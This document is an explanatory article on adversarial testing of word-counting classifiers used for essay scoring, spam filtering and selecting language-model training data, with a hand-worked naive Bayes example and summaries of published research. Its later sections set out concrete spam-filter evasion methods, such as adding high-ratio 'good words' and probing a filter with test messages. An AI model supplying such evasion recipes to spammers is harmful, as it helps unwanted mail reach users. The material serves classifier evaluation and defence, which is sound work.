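# Testing a Strong-or-Weak Text Classifier with Responses Written to Fool It

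## How a word-counting classifier sorts strong responses from weak ones

A response classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing strong or weak. Testing companies use them to mark essays and short answers, email services use them to filter out junk, and developers of language models use them to choose which web pages to train on. Adversarial testing is a way to find out what a classifier has learned. The tester writes responses that the classifier labels strong but a competent reader would call weak, or the reverse, and then works out which features of the text caused the error.

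The classifier learns from a collection of responses that human readers have labeled strong or weak. A training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those labels from the text alone. The procedure is not given a definition of a strong response, so the rule can use any pattern in the text that predicts the labels.

### From words to a verdict

The simplest classifiers treat a text as a bag of words, recording which words occur in it but not their order. Some versions also record short sequences, such as pairs of neighbouring words or runs of a few letters. "The Moon orbits the Earth" and "The Earth orbits the Moon" contain the same words, so a classifier that uses only single words must classify both sentences the same way, however it was trained. Word pairs distinguish them only slightly, because the only difference is that the first contains "Moon orbits" and the second contains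 "Earth orbits".

Each word in the classifier's vocabulary has a weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of the words it finds:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the response and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is that word's weight, and b is a constant starting value. If the total exceeds a threshold, the classifier classifies the response as strong. Each word's effect on the total is independent of the other words, so "correct" adds the same weight even when it follows "not".

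Training means finding the weights, and Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* describes two common ways to do it. One of them, naive Bayes, calculates the weights from word counts. Suppose "because" appears in 60 of every 100 strong responses and in 20 of every 100 weak ones. The ratio is 3, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. A word equally common in both groups gets a weight of zero, and a word more common in weak responses gets a negative one. (A fuller version also treats a word's absence as evidence, which changes the numbers but not the principle.) A word that appeared only in strong responses would get an infinite weight, so the procedure adds a small invented count to every word. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, among responses with the same label, the presence of one word doesn't affect the chance of seeing another. If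 "carbon" and "dioxide" always appear together, naive Bayes therefore counts the same evidence twice.

Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek call maximum entropy, treats the same sum as the logarithm of the odds that a response is strong. It adjusts all the weights together to make the human readers' labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Because the weights are adjusted together, "carbon" and "dioxide" share the credit. Lowd and Meek trained both kinds of filter on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages, with just under 290,000 features. When they set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail, logistic regression let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

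Both methods produce a list of weights and a threshold. The threshold remains a separate choice. Raising it rejects more weak responses but also more strong ones.

### The quality of interest and its stand-in

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities a marker cares about from the features a machine can count. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes Page's 1966 definitions. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality of interest, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox" is a measurable feature that the designer hopes will approximate it, such as the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones. Perelman compares a prox to a large library in a house, which suggests that the owner is well read, although anyone can buy books by the foot.

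Every feature in a bag of words is a prox, a measurable stand-in for the quality of interest, which is called the trin. Some proxes are closely tied to the trin, since a correct explanation of photosynthesis can hardly avoid the word "light". Others are shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but are not part of what makes a response strong. For example, the students who understood the topic may also have tended to write "furthermore". An ordinary accuracy test will not expose these shortcuts, because its responses come from the same sort of writers with the same habits. The words stop predicting strength when somebody writes responses that include them but lack the quality they stand for.

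Designers sometimes anticipate a shortcut and can then remove it before training. For *DataComp-LM*, a testbed for methods of choosing language models' training text, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built one classifier that used Wikipedia articles as its examples of good writing. Of those articles, 90% contain a "See Also" or "References" heading, and a classifier could have done well by looking for little else, so they deleted both headings before training. They also suspected that boilerplate repeated across a website's pages could become a "spurious" feature of the bad examples.

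### Three ways to build an adversarial response

An adversarial response is one that a person or a program produces to make the classifier's verdict differ from a competent human reader's. Classifying a weak response as strong is a false accept, and classifying a strong response as weak is a false reject. Spam researchers usually treat spam as the "positive" class, so their false negative (spam in the inbox) is a false accept in these terms.

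One way to test the classifier is to take a response that readers have already judged and alter something that should not affect its correct label, by padding it, swapping synonyms or changing the layout. If the classifier's label changes, the alteration caused it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, used this method on three filters that score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The filters were small neural networks, but the same method can be used on a word counter. A language model rewrote 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia, under instructions to change the presentation but not the information. Average scores rose on all three filters, from 1.19 to 1.49 on the least affected. Among pages that had originally scored two or lower, between 5% and a little over 7% reached the usual pass mark of three, depending on the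 filter.

In a counterfactual revision, the tester instead edits the text as little as possible so that its correct label flips, for example by swapping the words "Moon" and "Earth". The classifier fails the test if its verdict doesn't change. Because the original and the revision share nearly all their words, they also share nearly all their shortcut features, and the classifier can't use those shared features to tell the two apart.

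The tester can also write a response that is wrong from the start, such as a list of keywords, a string of random letters or an essay of fluent nonsense like those from Perelman's generator. This method needs no original response and can make the classifier fail spectacularly, but it is less informative about the causes. A nonsense essay may be long, full of rare words and neatly divided into paragraphs, so the tester has to remove these features one at a time to find out which of them earned the high score.

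All three depend on a claim about the correct label, which can't be checked with the classifier under test. Padding may have made an answer worse, or accidentally better. A small edit may leave an answer half right instead of wrong. A bare list of correct keywords may deserve some credit under the marking scheme. So a person has to judge the responses without seeing the classifier's labels.

That judgment also should not come from whatever produced the training labels. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz studied filters trained on a language model's ratings, so they asked students to rate 100 documents by the same criteria, with three students rating each document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a similar language model. A test judged by the language model would have missed that inflation. But the comparison was a check on the labels, not on the rewriting. The claim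 that the rewritten pages were no more educational than the originals rests mainly on the instruction given to the rewriting model, and a clearer layout can make a page more useful to a learner.

Human labels can also be wrong or inconsistent. Lowd and Meek point out that email users mislabel messages by accident or on purpose, and sometimes disagree about what spam is. They therefore considered the raw error rates on their test set meaningless and reported only comparisons between filters.

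### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the weights. This makes a linear score almost trivial to beat, because the attacker can sort the words by weight and add the most helpful ones to the response until the total crosses the threshold. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only verdicts and has to submit a text, change a word and submit it again. In a no-access attack, the attacker sees neither and has to guess from general knowledge of how strong and weak responses differ. Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, which added words typical of legitimate mail, include both black-box attacks, called "active", and no-access attacks, called "passive".

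Some real cases do not fit this scheme. Perelman and his students never saw the weights of e-rater, the essay scorer made by the testing company ETS, but they had a published description of its features and could get scores by submitting essays to a practice website.

What a successful attack shows depends on how much access the attacker had. A white-box attack can reveal a weakness that no student or spammer would find. If a no-access attack works, outsiders can find the weakness by guessing, and some of them probably will.

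### Measuring the damage

The false accept rate is the share of weak responses that the classifier calls strong. It means little without the share of strong responses that the classifier calls weak, since a classifier that calls everything weak has a false accept rate of zero. Lowd and Meek therefore set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail before comparing them. The rejection rate is the share of a set of responses that the classifier calls weak. For weak adversarial responses it equals one minus the false accept rate, so higher is better, but for genuine strong responses every rejection is an error.

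Essay scorers usually give a number instead of a yes or no, and researchers then measure how far machine and human scores agree. Quadratic weighted kappa takes the difference between the two scores on each response and squares it, so a disagreement of three points costs nine times as much as a disagreement of one. It compares the total with the total to be expected if the same scores were paired at random:

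kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

A high kappa on ordinary responses is very little evidence of how a classifier handles adversarial ones, so adversarial responses need to be counted separately. For example, if human and machine scores for 1,000 essays marked from 1 to 6 both average 3.5 with a variance of 1, and the average squared disagreement is 0.5, kappa is 0.75. If five nonsense essays are then added, and the human readers give each a 1 while the machine gives each a 6, kappa falls only to about 0.70, even though the machine is as wrong about all five as the scale allows.

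### Where word counting survives

Word counting is still used where there is too much text for slower methods. The main current example is selecting training text for language models, usually with fastText, an open-source program that assigns a short list of numbers to every word, averages the lists over the document and classifies the average. With two labels, this reduces to one weight per word, so the result is the linear score described above divided by the length of the text.

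Word-counting classifiers such as fastText are used because they need less computation. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the report on a family of small language models, estimates that filtering 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6,000 GPU hours with a language-model classifier. FastText takes under 1,000 hours on one server with 80 ordinary processors. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish language model, trained fastText on about 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions made by a slower neural network. FastText ran about 90 times as fast as the network and agreed with it on 94.4% of new cases. That figure measures only how well fastText imitated the network, which had itself learned from a language model's ratings and matched them exactly only 70.7% of the time.

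The best-known filter of this type comes from DataComp-LM. Li and colleagues trained it on 400,000 documents, using single words and word pairs as features. Half were good examples, made up of synthetic instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5 and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were random web pages, which counted as bad examples regardless of quality. The filter keeps the top-scoring 10% of the web. Language models trained on the result averaged 41.0 on the project's main set of tests, against 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the good examples, and fastText beat several more elaborate filters. *FLUX* (2026), a pipeline for preparing training text, uses the classifier unchanged, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) includes it as a comparison.

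Here, "strong" text is text that produces better language models. Li and colleagues found human judgments of quality to be of limited help in identifying it, so the filter isn't necessarily wrong when it keeps a page that a careful reader would reject. But some of its scores are hard to defend by any standard. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, trained a fastText filter in the same way and inspected the texts with the highest and lowest scores. Many of the texts with a 0% probability of being good were well formed and read like news articles, while many of those at 100% were noise. They hypothesize that news scored low because it is common on the web and rare among questions and answers, and that the code and mathematics in OpenHermes taught the filter to favour strings of symbols. They give examples instead of an error rate, and they were promoting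 a rival method.

*AboutMe* (2024), which predates DataComp-LM, gives some support to the explanation about news. It examined quality filters whose good examples were pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia, and those filters gave news sites high scores. So the same kind of writing can score high or low depending on whether it was grouped with the good or the bad examples in the training data. Even two widely used filters select pages from largely different sites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most high-quality pages under each filter, and only 368 appeared on both lists.

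Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer a more general account. An ideal classifier of this type ranks a page by the probability of finding it among the good examples divided by the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. A page can therefore score well by resembling the good examples or by being unlike most web pages. In several of their experiments, strict filtering raised models' scores on a school science test, but those models predicted the good examples worse than models trained on unfiltered text. They conclude that these filters measure something close to similarity of style or subject. Their classifiers used neural representations of documents instead of fastText, but the argument about the ratio does not depend on that.

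*Organize the Web* (2025) reproduced the DataComp-LM filter's mixture of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category. This recovered only 35% of the filter's average benefit, so most of the benefit must come from which pages the word counter chooses within a category. The same test recovered 84% of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu, one of the educational filters that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested.

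One possible explanation is that the filter favours pages containing exam questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English language models, argues that some quality filters raise the share of leaked test material. The training data of the language model OLMo-2, which included DataComp-LM's filtered text, contained exact copies of 24% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Its predecessor's training data contained copies of 1%, but the two training sets also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues had already removed the overlaps they could detect from their own data and trained again, and accuracy on MMLU rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. Leaked questions therefore probably do not account for the filter's success on that exam.

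## A small classifier built, fooled and retrained by hand

A classifier with a vocabulary of four words is small enough to train, attack and retrain on paper. The classifier below and the answers it learns from are invented, but it uses the same arithmetic as a real naive Bayes classifier.

Suppose a teacher asks why ice floats on water. According to USGS, the United States Geological Survey, water becomes about 9% less dense when it freezes, because its molecules line up in a lattice that holds them further apart. The teacher marks four answers as strong:

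- "Because frozen water is less dense than liquid water."
- "Because the molecules in ice are further apart, which makes it less dense."
- "Because its molecules spread out when it freezes, so a litre of ice weighs less."
- "Because water expands when it freezes and becomes less dense."

The teacher marks four others as weak:

- "It just does."
- "Ice is just cold water."
- "Because it is frozen."
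- "Ice is very dense."

The classifier checks each answer only for the words "because", "dense", "molecules" and "just". It estimates how likely each word is to appear in a strong answer and in a weak one, using the formula (k + 1) / (N + 2), where N is the number of answers with that label and k is the number of those that contain the word. The added 1 is the small invented count mentioned earlier, and the added 2 reflects the two possibilities for each word, present or absent.

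| Word | Strong answers with it | Weak answers with it | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Factor if present | Factor if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| because | 4 | 1 | 5/6 | 2/6 | 5/2 | 1/4 |
| dense | 3 | 1 | 4/6 | 2/6 | 2 | 1/2 |
| molecules | 2 | 0 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 3 | 3/5 |
| just | 0 | 2 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The last two columns are ratios. An answer with "because" in it is 5/6 ÷ 2/6 = 5/2 times as likely among strong answers as among weak ones, and an answer without it is 1/6 ÷ 4/6 = 1/4 times as likely. The classifier starts from even odds, since the teacher supplied equal numbers of each label. For each word in the vocabulary, it then multiplies the odds by the ratio for that word being present or absent. If the result is above 1, it labels the answer strong.

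Take three new answers. The first is correct, the second is false and the third is correct but in plain words.

"Because ice is less dense than water."
5/2 × 2 × 3/5 × 5/3 = 5

"Because the molecules in ice are packed closer together, it is more dense than water."
5/2 × 2 × 3 × 5/3 = 25

"A litre of ice weighs less than a litre of water."
1/4 × 1/2 × 3/5 × 5/3 = 1/8

The odds of "strong" are 5 to 1 for the ordinary correct answer, 25 to 1 for the false one and 1 to 8 for the plain correct one. The classifier therefore wrongly accepts the false answer and wrongly rejects the plain correct one, and it gives the false answer higher odds than either correct answer.

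The plain answer fails because of the words it leaves out. Stanford NLP's *The Bernoulli model*, a textbook page on this version of naive Bayes, contrasts it with the multinomial version, in which missing words have no effect. With the same four-word vocabulary, a multinomial classifier would give the plain answer even odds of being strong or weak.

### Why the context of a word makes no difference

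An answer containing none of the four words has odds of 1/8. Adding "because" replaces a factor of 1/4 with 5/2, which multiplies the odds by 10. Adding "molecules" multiplies them by 5, "dense" by 4, and "just" by 1/5. The weights are the natural logarithms of these multipliers: 2.30, 1.61, 1.39 and −1.61 for "because", "molecules", "dense" and "just". The starting value is the natural logarithm of 1/8, or −2.08, and the threshold is 0.

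These numbers stay the same whatever the rest of the answer contains. If two answers differ only in that one contains word i, their scores differ by wᵢ. In the teacher's strong answers, "dense" always follows "less". The classifier recorded "dense" but not "less", so it adds the same weight for "dense" in "more dense" and "not dense" as in "less dense". Logistic regression, which also adds up one weight per word, would do the same.

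### A recipe for fooling it

The attacker first ranks the words by weight. A "good word" moves the score towards the verdict the attacker wants, and the best one for a false accept is "because". It is enough by itself (1/8 × 10 = 1.25), so "Because it is frozen" passes, although the teacher had given it as an example of a weak answer.

Adding good words and removing bad ones turns most weak answers into strong ones. "It just does" has odds of 1/8 × 1/5 = 1/40. "Because it just does" has odds of 1/4, which is still too low, but "Because it does" has odds of 1.25 and passes. "Because of molecules" has odds of 1/8 × 10 × 5 = 6.25, higher than the correct answer about density. Each good word needs to appear only once, however long the text is, because this type of classifier does not count repetitions. Stanford NLP gives the example that such a classifier might assign a whole book to the subject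 of China because it contains the word "China" once.

The attacker can also keep the same words but change their combined meaning. "Because water is less dense than ice" reverses the claim and keeps the odds at 5 to 1. Shuffling the words of a real student's answer is a cruder way to do the same thing. Negation also works. "Because ice is not less dense than water" still gets 5 to 1 because "not" is outside the vocabulary. A larger classifier might have a negative weight for "not", but that weight lowers the score by a fixed amount, which another good word can offset.

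To cause a false reject, the attacker writes a correct answer that avoids the rewarded words and perhaps includes a penalised one. "Ice is just lighter than water for its size" is true, but the classifier gives it odds of 1/40, the same as "It just does".

The same steps can be used on any classifier that adds up word weights, not only this one about ice. An attacker can rank the words by weight, add those with high weights, remove those with low weights, reorder the text, negate its claims, and write correct answers without the rewarded vocabulary. An attacker who can't see the weights has to estimate or guess the ranking, but the other steps stay the same.

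### Retraining on the answers that fooled it

The obvious remedy is adversarial training. The teacher adds the false answer about packed molecules to the training data, together with "Because cold makes the molecules dense, and dense things float", and labels both weak. The teacher also adds "A litre of ice weighs less than a litre of water" and "Water swells when it freezes, so ice weighs less for its size", and labels both strong. Each label now has six answers, so the denominators become 8.

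| Word | Strong answers with it | Weak answers with it | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Factor if present | Factor if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| because | 4 | 3 | 5/8 | 4/8 | 5/4 | 3/4 |
| dense | 3 | 3 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 1 | 1 |
| molecules | 2 | 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |
| just | 0 | 2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 7/5 |

The three test answers now come out as follows:

Ordinary correct answer: 5/4 × 1 × 1 × 7/5 = 1.75

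False answer: 5/4 × 1 × 1 × 7/5 = 1.75

Plain correct answer: 3/4 × 1 × 1 × 7/5 = 1.05

"Dense" and "molecules" are now equally common in strong and weak answers, so they don't affect the odds. The false answer still passes. A higher threshold can't help, because the false answer has the same odds as the ordinary correct one and better odds than the plain one.

The plain answer also passes, but its odds are 1.05, the same as for a blank page. The retrained classifier labels every answer strong unless it contains "just". It gets two of the four added answers right, while the original got none. But it now accepts "Ice is very dense", which the original rejected, and it gets six of the teacher's first eight answers right, down from seven.

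### Failures of the data and failures of the representation

Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, gives a test for whether more training examples can fix an error. The test is to add the misclassified text to the training data with its correct label, retrain, and check whether the classifier now gets the training data right. If it does, Meek calls the mistake a boundary error, caused by the training data. If it doesn't, the mistake is a representation error when no available setting of the weights could fit all the labels, or a learner error when suitable weights exist but the training procedure didn't find them.

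The original classifier's mistake on "Because it is frozen" was a learner error, since giving one point each for "because", "dense" and "molecules" and requiring two points to pass would have sorted all eight answers correctly. Naive Bayes did not find those weights because it estimates each word's weight separately. Meek proves that logistic regression without a penalty on large weights always finds a rule that fits the training labels if one exists.

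The false answer and the teacher's second strong answer both contain "because", "dense" and "molecules" and lack "just", so the classifier cannot tell them apart. Wording the examples differently would not have avoided this if the word counts stayed the same. When three of the four strong answers contain "dense" and two contain "molecules", at least one must contain both, and all four contain "because".

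The retrained classifier has another difficulty, which would remain even without that clash. Among its training answers, those with neither "because" nor "dense" include strong ones, and so do those with both. "Because it is frozen" has only the first word, "Ice is very dense" has only the second, and both are weak. None of the answers needed for this conflict contains "molecules" or "just". Let the starting value be b, the two weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold t. The strong answers require

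b > t and b + w₁ + w₂ > t,

and the weak ones require

b + w₁ ≤ t and b + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 2t, while adding the other two gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t. These can't both be true. The features distinguish these answers, but adding their weights can't produce the required labels.

Now add a fifth word to the vocabulary, "less". All four of the original strong answers contain it and none of the weak ones do, so before retraining its factors are 5 if present and 1/5 if absent. The attacks still work at first. The false answer, which lacks "less", has odds of 25 × 1/5 = 5, and the plain correct answer, which has it, gets 1/8 × 5 = 5/8. After retraining on the same four extra answers, the factors for "less" are 7 and 1/7:

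False answer: 1.75 × 1/7 = 0.25

Plain correct answer: 1.05 × 7 = 7.35

The five-word classifier gets all twelve training answers right. The same attack therefore reveals a problem with the data if the vocabulary includes "less" and a problem with the representation if it doesn't, though the two cases look the same before retraining.

A real classifier with a vocabulary of thousands of words would normally include "less", so it would be less easily fooled than the four-word one. But "less" is only another shortcut feature. The retrained five-word classifier gives odds of 1.75 × 7 = 12.25 to the false sentence "Because the molecules in ice are less spread out, it is more dense than water".

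### Why no weights can recover the order

However large the vocabulary, some pairs of answers stay inseparable, like the earlier sentences about the Moon and the Earth. "Ice is less dense than water" and "Water is less dense than ice" both consist of "ice", "is", "less", "dense", "than" and "water". So every xᵢ in the formula for the score has the same value in both. The difference between their scores is

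w₁(x₁ − x₁′) + w₂(x₂ − x₂′) + … + wₙ(xₙ − xₙ′) = 0,

where the primes mark the second sentence. Every bracket is zero, so the weights don't matter. More training data changes only the weights, and a different threshold is still compared with two equal scores. Replacing the sum with a neural network would not help either, as long as the network receives only the bag of words, because identical inputs produce identical outputs.

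The reversed sentence is a counterfactual revision that shares every word with the original. On a test made of such pairs, a two-label classifier gets exactly one answer right in each pair and scores 50%. If the teacher adds both sentences to the training data, the classifier receives the same bag of words twice, with contradictory labels. Meek points out that a program can't in general tell this from a labelling mistake. A person has to look at the conflicting examples and decide whether to correct a label or add a feature.

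A program that represents words as lists of numbers, as fastText does, still ignores word order if it averages the lists. *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) measured no sensitivity to word order in averaged word vectors. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025), which proposes an improved set of vectors, lists the same insensitivity among its limitations.

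In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) used comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" to test whether a program could tell if a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. When the true and contradictory sentences differed only in word order, a bag-of-words model scored 50.0%, and InferSent, a neural network that reads words in sequence, scored 50.4%.

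InferSent and the bag of words had nearly identical scores for different reasons. The bag of words could not have scored above 50% however it was trained. In InferSent's training data, only 8.5% of the 1,000 sentence pairs with the most words in common were contradictions, so the network had probably learned to treat shared words as a sign of agreement. When Dasgupta and colleagues retrained it from scratch with 40,000 comparisons mixed into the original data, its accuracy on all types of comparison rose from 45% to nearly 100%, and it did no worse on the original test.

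### Word pairs and longer sequences

The classifier can also record pairs of neighbouring words. This separates the two sentences about ice, because only the correct one contains "ice is". With enough examples, the classifier can learn suitable weights for such pairs.

It can't do so for "The solid form is less dense than the liquid form" and "The liquid form is less dense than the solid form". Both contain the pairs "the solid", "solid form", "form is", "is less", "less dense", "dense than", "than the", "the liquid" and "liquid form". In general, swapping two stretches that begin with the same item and end with the same item, here "the solid form" and "the liquid form", leaves the pairs unchanged. Kontorovich and Trachtenberg (2011), in *Unique decodability of bigram counts by finite automata*, work out exactly which sequences can be recovered from their pair counts. Their smallest example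 of two sequences that can't be told apart is "katana" and "kanata", which contain the same letter pairs.

Sequences of three words separate the two sentences about forms, because only one contains "solid form is". But the attacker can lengthen the beginnings and endings that the swapped phrases share. "Water in the solid state of matter is less dense than water in the liquid state of matter" has the same sequences of up to four words as its reversal. Both swapped phrases begin with "water in the" and end with "state of matter", so a sequence needs at least five words to include both "solid" or "liquid" and a word outside the phrase. Recording which words occur near each other, even if they aren't adjacent, reduces the ambiguity, but *Sequence graphs realizations and ambiguity in language models* (2024) notes that several texts can still share one such record.

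Longer sequences also have a practical drawback. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and a trillion triples, most of which will never occur in the training data. Each sequence is also a separate feature, so a classifier that learns a weight for "I love" learns nothing from it about "we love", as *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) explains. Similarly, a teacher who corrects the weights for "ice is" and "water is" leaves the weight for "icebergs are" unchanged.

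Using word pairs can still reduce errors. *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014) compares methods of classifying single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Naive Bayes misclassified 18.2% of them using single words and 16.9% using word pairs, compared with 12.2% for the learned representation the paper proposes. But an ordinary test set like this one contains few deliberately reordered sentences, so these results understate how much ignoring word order hurts a classifier under attack.

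*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) used reordered sentences to test whether programs could tell if two sentences meant the same thing. Many pairs resembled "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Human raters checked the labels. The programs had first learned from pairs of questions on the website Quora, where sentences with identical words usually mean the same thing.

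A model using single words and word pairs classified 83.2% of ordinary Quora questions correctly, but only 29.0% of the reordered ones. Retraining it with about 12,000 reordered examples raised the second figure to 30.0%. BERT, a neural language model that takes the whole sentence into account, improved from 33.5% to 85.0% on the reordered questions with the same extra data and stayed at 90.5% on ordinary ones. So neither model had learned to handle reordering from the original Quora data, and only BERT could learn it from the added examples.

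### Reading the result of a retraining test

A classifier's accuracy can rise after retraining even if it hasn't learned what the test was about. Another model in the *PAWS* experiment compares the words in two sentences without using their order, and its accuracy rose from 33.3% to 67.4% after retraining. Only about 31% of those pairs were true paraphrases, so always answering "no" would have scored around 69%. On a more balanced set drawn from Wikipedia, the same model scored 57.1%, against about 56% for always answering "no". Zhang and colleagues then gave it word representations that included information about the surrounding sentence, and it reached 68.6%. This result is much better evidence of what the model had lacked, because it came from changing the representation.

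Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned retraining into a general diagnostic. They took models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, trained them further on a small number of adversarial examples, and measured accuracy on both the original and the adversarial test. Some of the adversarial sentences ended with an irrelevant "and true is true" or "and false is not true". For one of the models, 100 examples closed over 90% of the accuracy gap between the two tests with little harm to the original score, which suggests that the weakness came from missing training data. Retraining on misspelled words barely helped, even for a version of the model that took individual letters as input, so that weakness was not simply a lack of access to letters.

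The results for sentences involving numbers were harder to interpret. Again, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but accuracy on the original test fell substantially. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that the model had learned arithmetic from so few examples, and found that three simple rules could answer over 80% of the number questions correctly. In 35% of the questions, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct label.

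## Spam filters and the words that got spam delivered

Email spammers were adding innocent words to their messages before researchers studied the practice. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces research on these attacks to work on spam filters in 2004 and 2005. It corrects a common belief that the research began in 2014 with altered images that fooled neural networks.

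Spam filters add up evidence of spam and block a message whose total exceeds the threshold, so the good words a spammer adds have negative weights. The ice classifier scores in the opposite direction.

### Filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described filtering as a game between a filter designer and a spammer. The designer moves first and trains a naive Bayes filter on mail that nobody has tampered with. The spammer then alters spam messages to get them past this filter, but can't alter legitimate mail. The designer replies with a new filter that allows for the alterations.

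Each change to a message lowers the spammer's payoff, and each delivered message raises it by a fixed amount. A message with too many changes no longer sells the product. The spammer therefore looks for the disguise that gets past the filter with the smallest loss, and uses it only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery. The designer gains one point for each correct verdict, loses one for each delivered spam message, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked, depending on the experiment.

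If every added word costs the same, the spammer gets the cheapest disguise by adding the best words first. Such a disguise contains no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one of them would get the message blocked again. The designer can use this. For each incoming message x′, the new filter estimates how likely spam is to arrive in that form:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

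A message that got past the old filter only because of one good word now looks suspicious, since it could easily be a disguised version of common spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives the number of spam messages delivered when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10 points.

| What the spammer could do | Ordinary filter | New filter |
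|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the new filter almost completely reversed this effect. The new filter also blocked at most one legitimate message, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

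These results depend on each player knowing the other's costs and methods. The spammer sees the weights, and the designer knows exactly how the spammer will use them. If disguising a message is worthwhile for the spammer, the new filter treats the undisguised original as something spammers never send and gives it no chance of being spam. A spammer who sent the original anyway would get it delivered.

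Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, and it never reached a stable state. Once the spammer had used a set of good words, they appeared in so much spam that they stopped being good. The spammer then switched to other words, the first set became rare in spam again, and after another round of training it was good again.

### What a word is worth

Because real spammers can't read a filter's weights, Lowd and Meek asked how well a spammer could do by guessing, or by sending messages to see which ones the filter blocked. They attacked the two Hotmail filters described earlier, naive Bayes and logistic regression. The messages used for evaluation came from the first eight days of May 2004, after the training period, and from different users.

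The two filters score messages on different scales, so Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights to put the median blocked spam message at a distance of 1 from the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then moves a message 1% of that distance toward the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 is enough to deliver half of the spam that the filter currently blocks.

### Guessing without feedback

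The simplest no-access attack adds random dictionary words to a message, and it backfires. The average dictionary word had a positive weight in both filters, so adding it made a message look more like spam. Against naive Bayes, 132 random words would have doubled the median message's distance from the threshold. Lowd and Meek credit the explanation to Graham-Cumming, who had noted that most email was now spam and that many spammers were already padding their messages with random words. An arbitrary dictionary word was therefore more likely to appear in spam than in legitimate mail, and the filters had learned this pattern from the earlier padding.

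Another approach is to add the most frequent words in ordinary English. This helps only a little, because most of these words are also frequent in spam. A better method is to divide each word's frequency in ordinary English by its frequency in a sample of spam, which is easy to collect, and add the words with the highest ratios. This is close to the calculation naive Bayes uses, but with public texts in place of private mail.

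The table shows how many words the median blocked message would need.

| Source of ordinary English | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, logistic regression | High-ratio words, naive Bayes | High-ratio words, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
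| Usenet posts, 1992 | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Lowd and Meek summarise this as 150 words or fewer to get spam past either filter. That assumes the spammer picks the right source of words, and the best source for one filter is the worst for the other. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use would do best with spoken English, and would need about 256 words to be safe. These figures are estimates from typical word weights, not counts of messages that got through.

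### Searching with test messages

A spammer with an account behind the filter can send test messages to that account and see which arrive. Most reveal little, because a typical spam message scores so far above the threshold that no single word changes how the filter classifies it. Lowd and Meek's black-box attack therefore begins by finding a message right at the threshold.

The spammer starts with one legitimate message and one spam message. The spammer removes words from the legitimate message one at a time, then adds words from the spam message one at a time, until the filter blocks the result. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 0. The spammer sees only the last column.

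| Message | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| agenda Thursday | −0.85 | delivered |
| Thursday | −0.50 | delivered |
| (blank) | −0.30 | delivered |
| cheap | −0.20 | delivered |
| cheap pills | 0.05 | blocked |

The last two messages differ by one word and have different verdicts. "Cheap pills" is only just spam, so the spammer can use it to test every word in the dictionary. If "cheap pills committee" gets through, "committee" is a good word. This test misses a word with a weight of −0.02, which is too weak to bring the score down to the threshold, but such a word wouldn't be much use anyway. The search can fail if the final word has a very large weight, because the blocked message may then be too far above the threshold for any single word to get it through. In that case, the spammer can start again from a different pair of messages.

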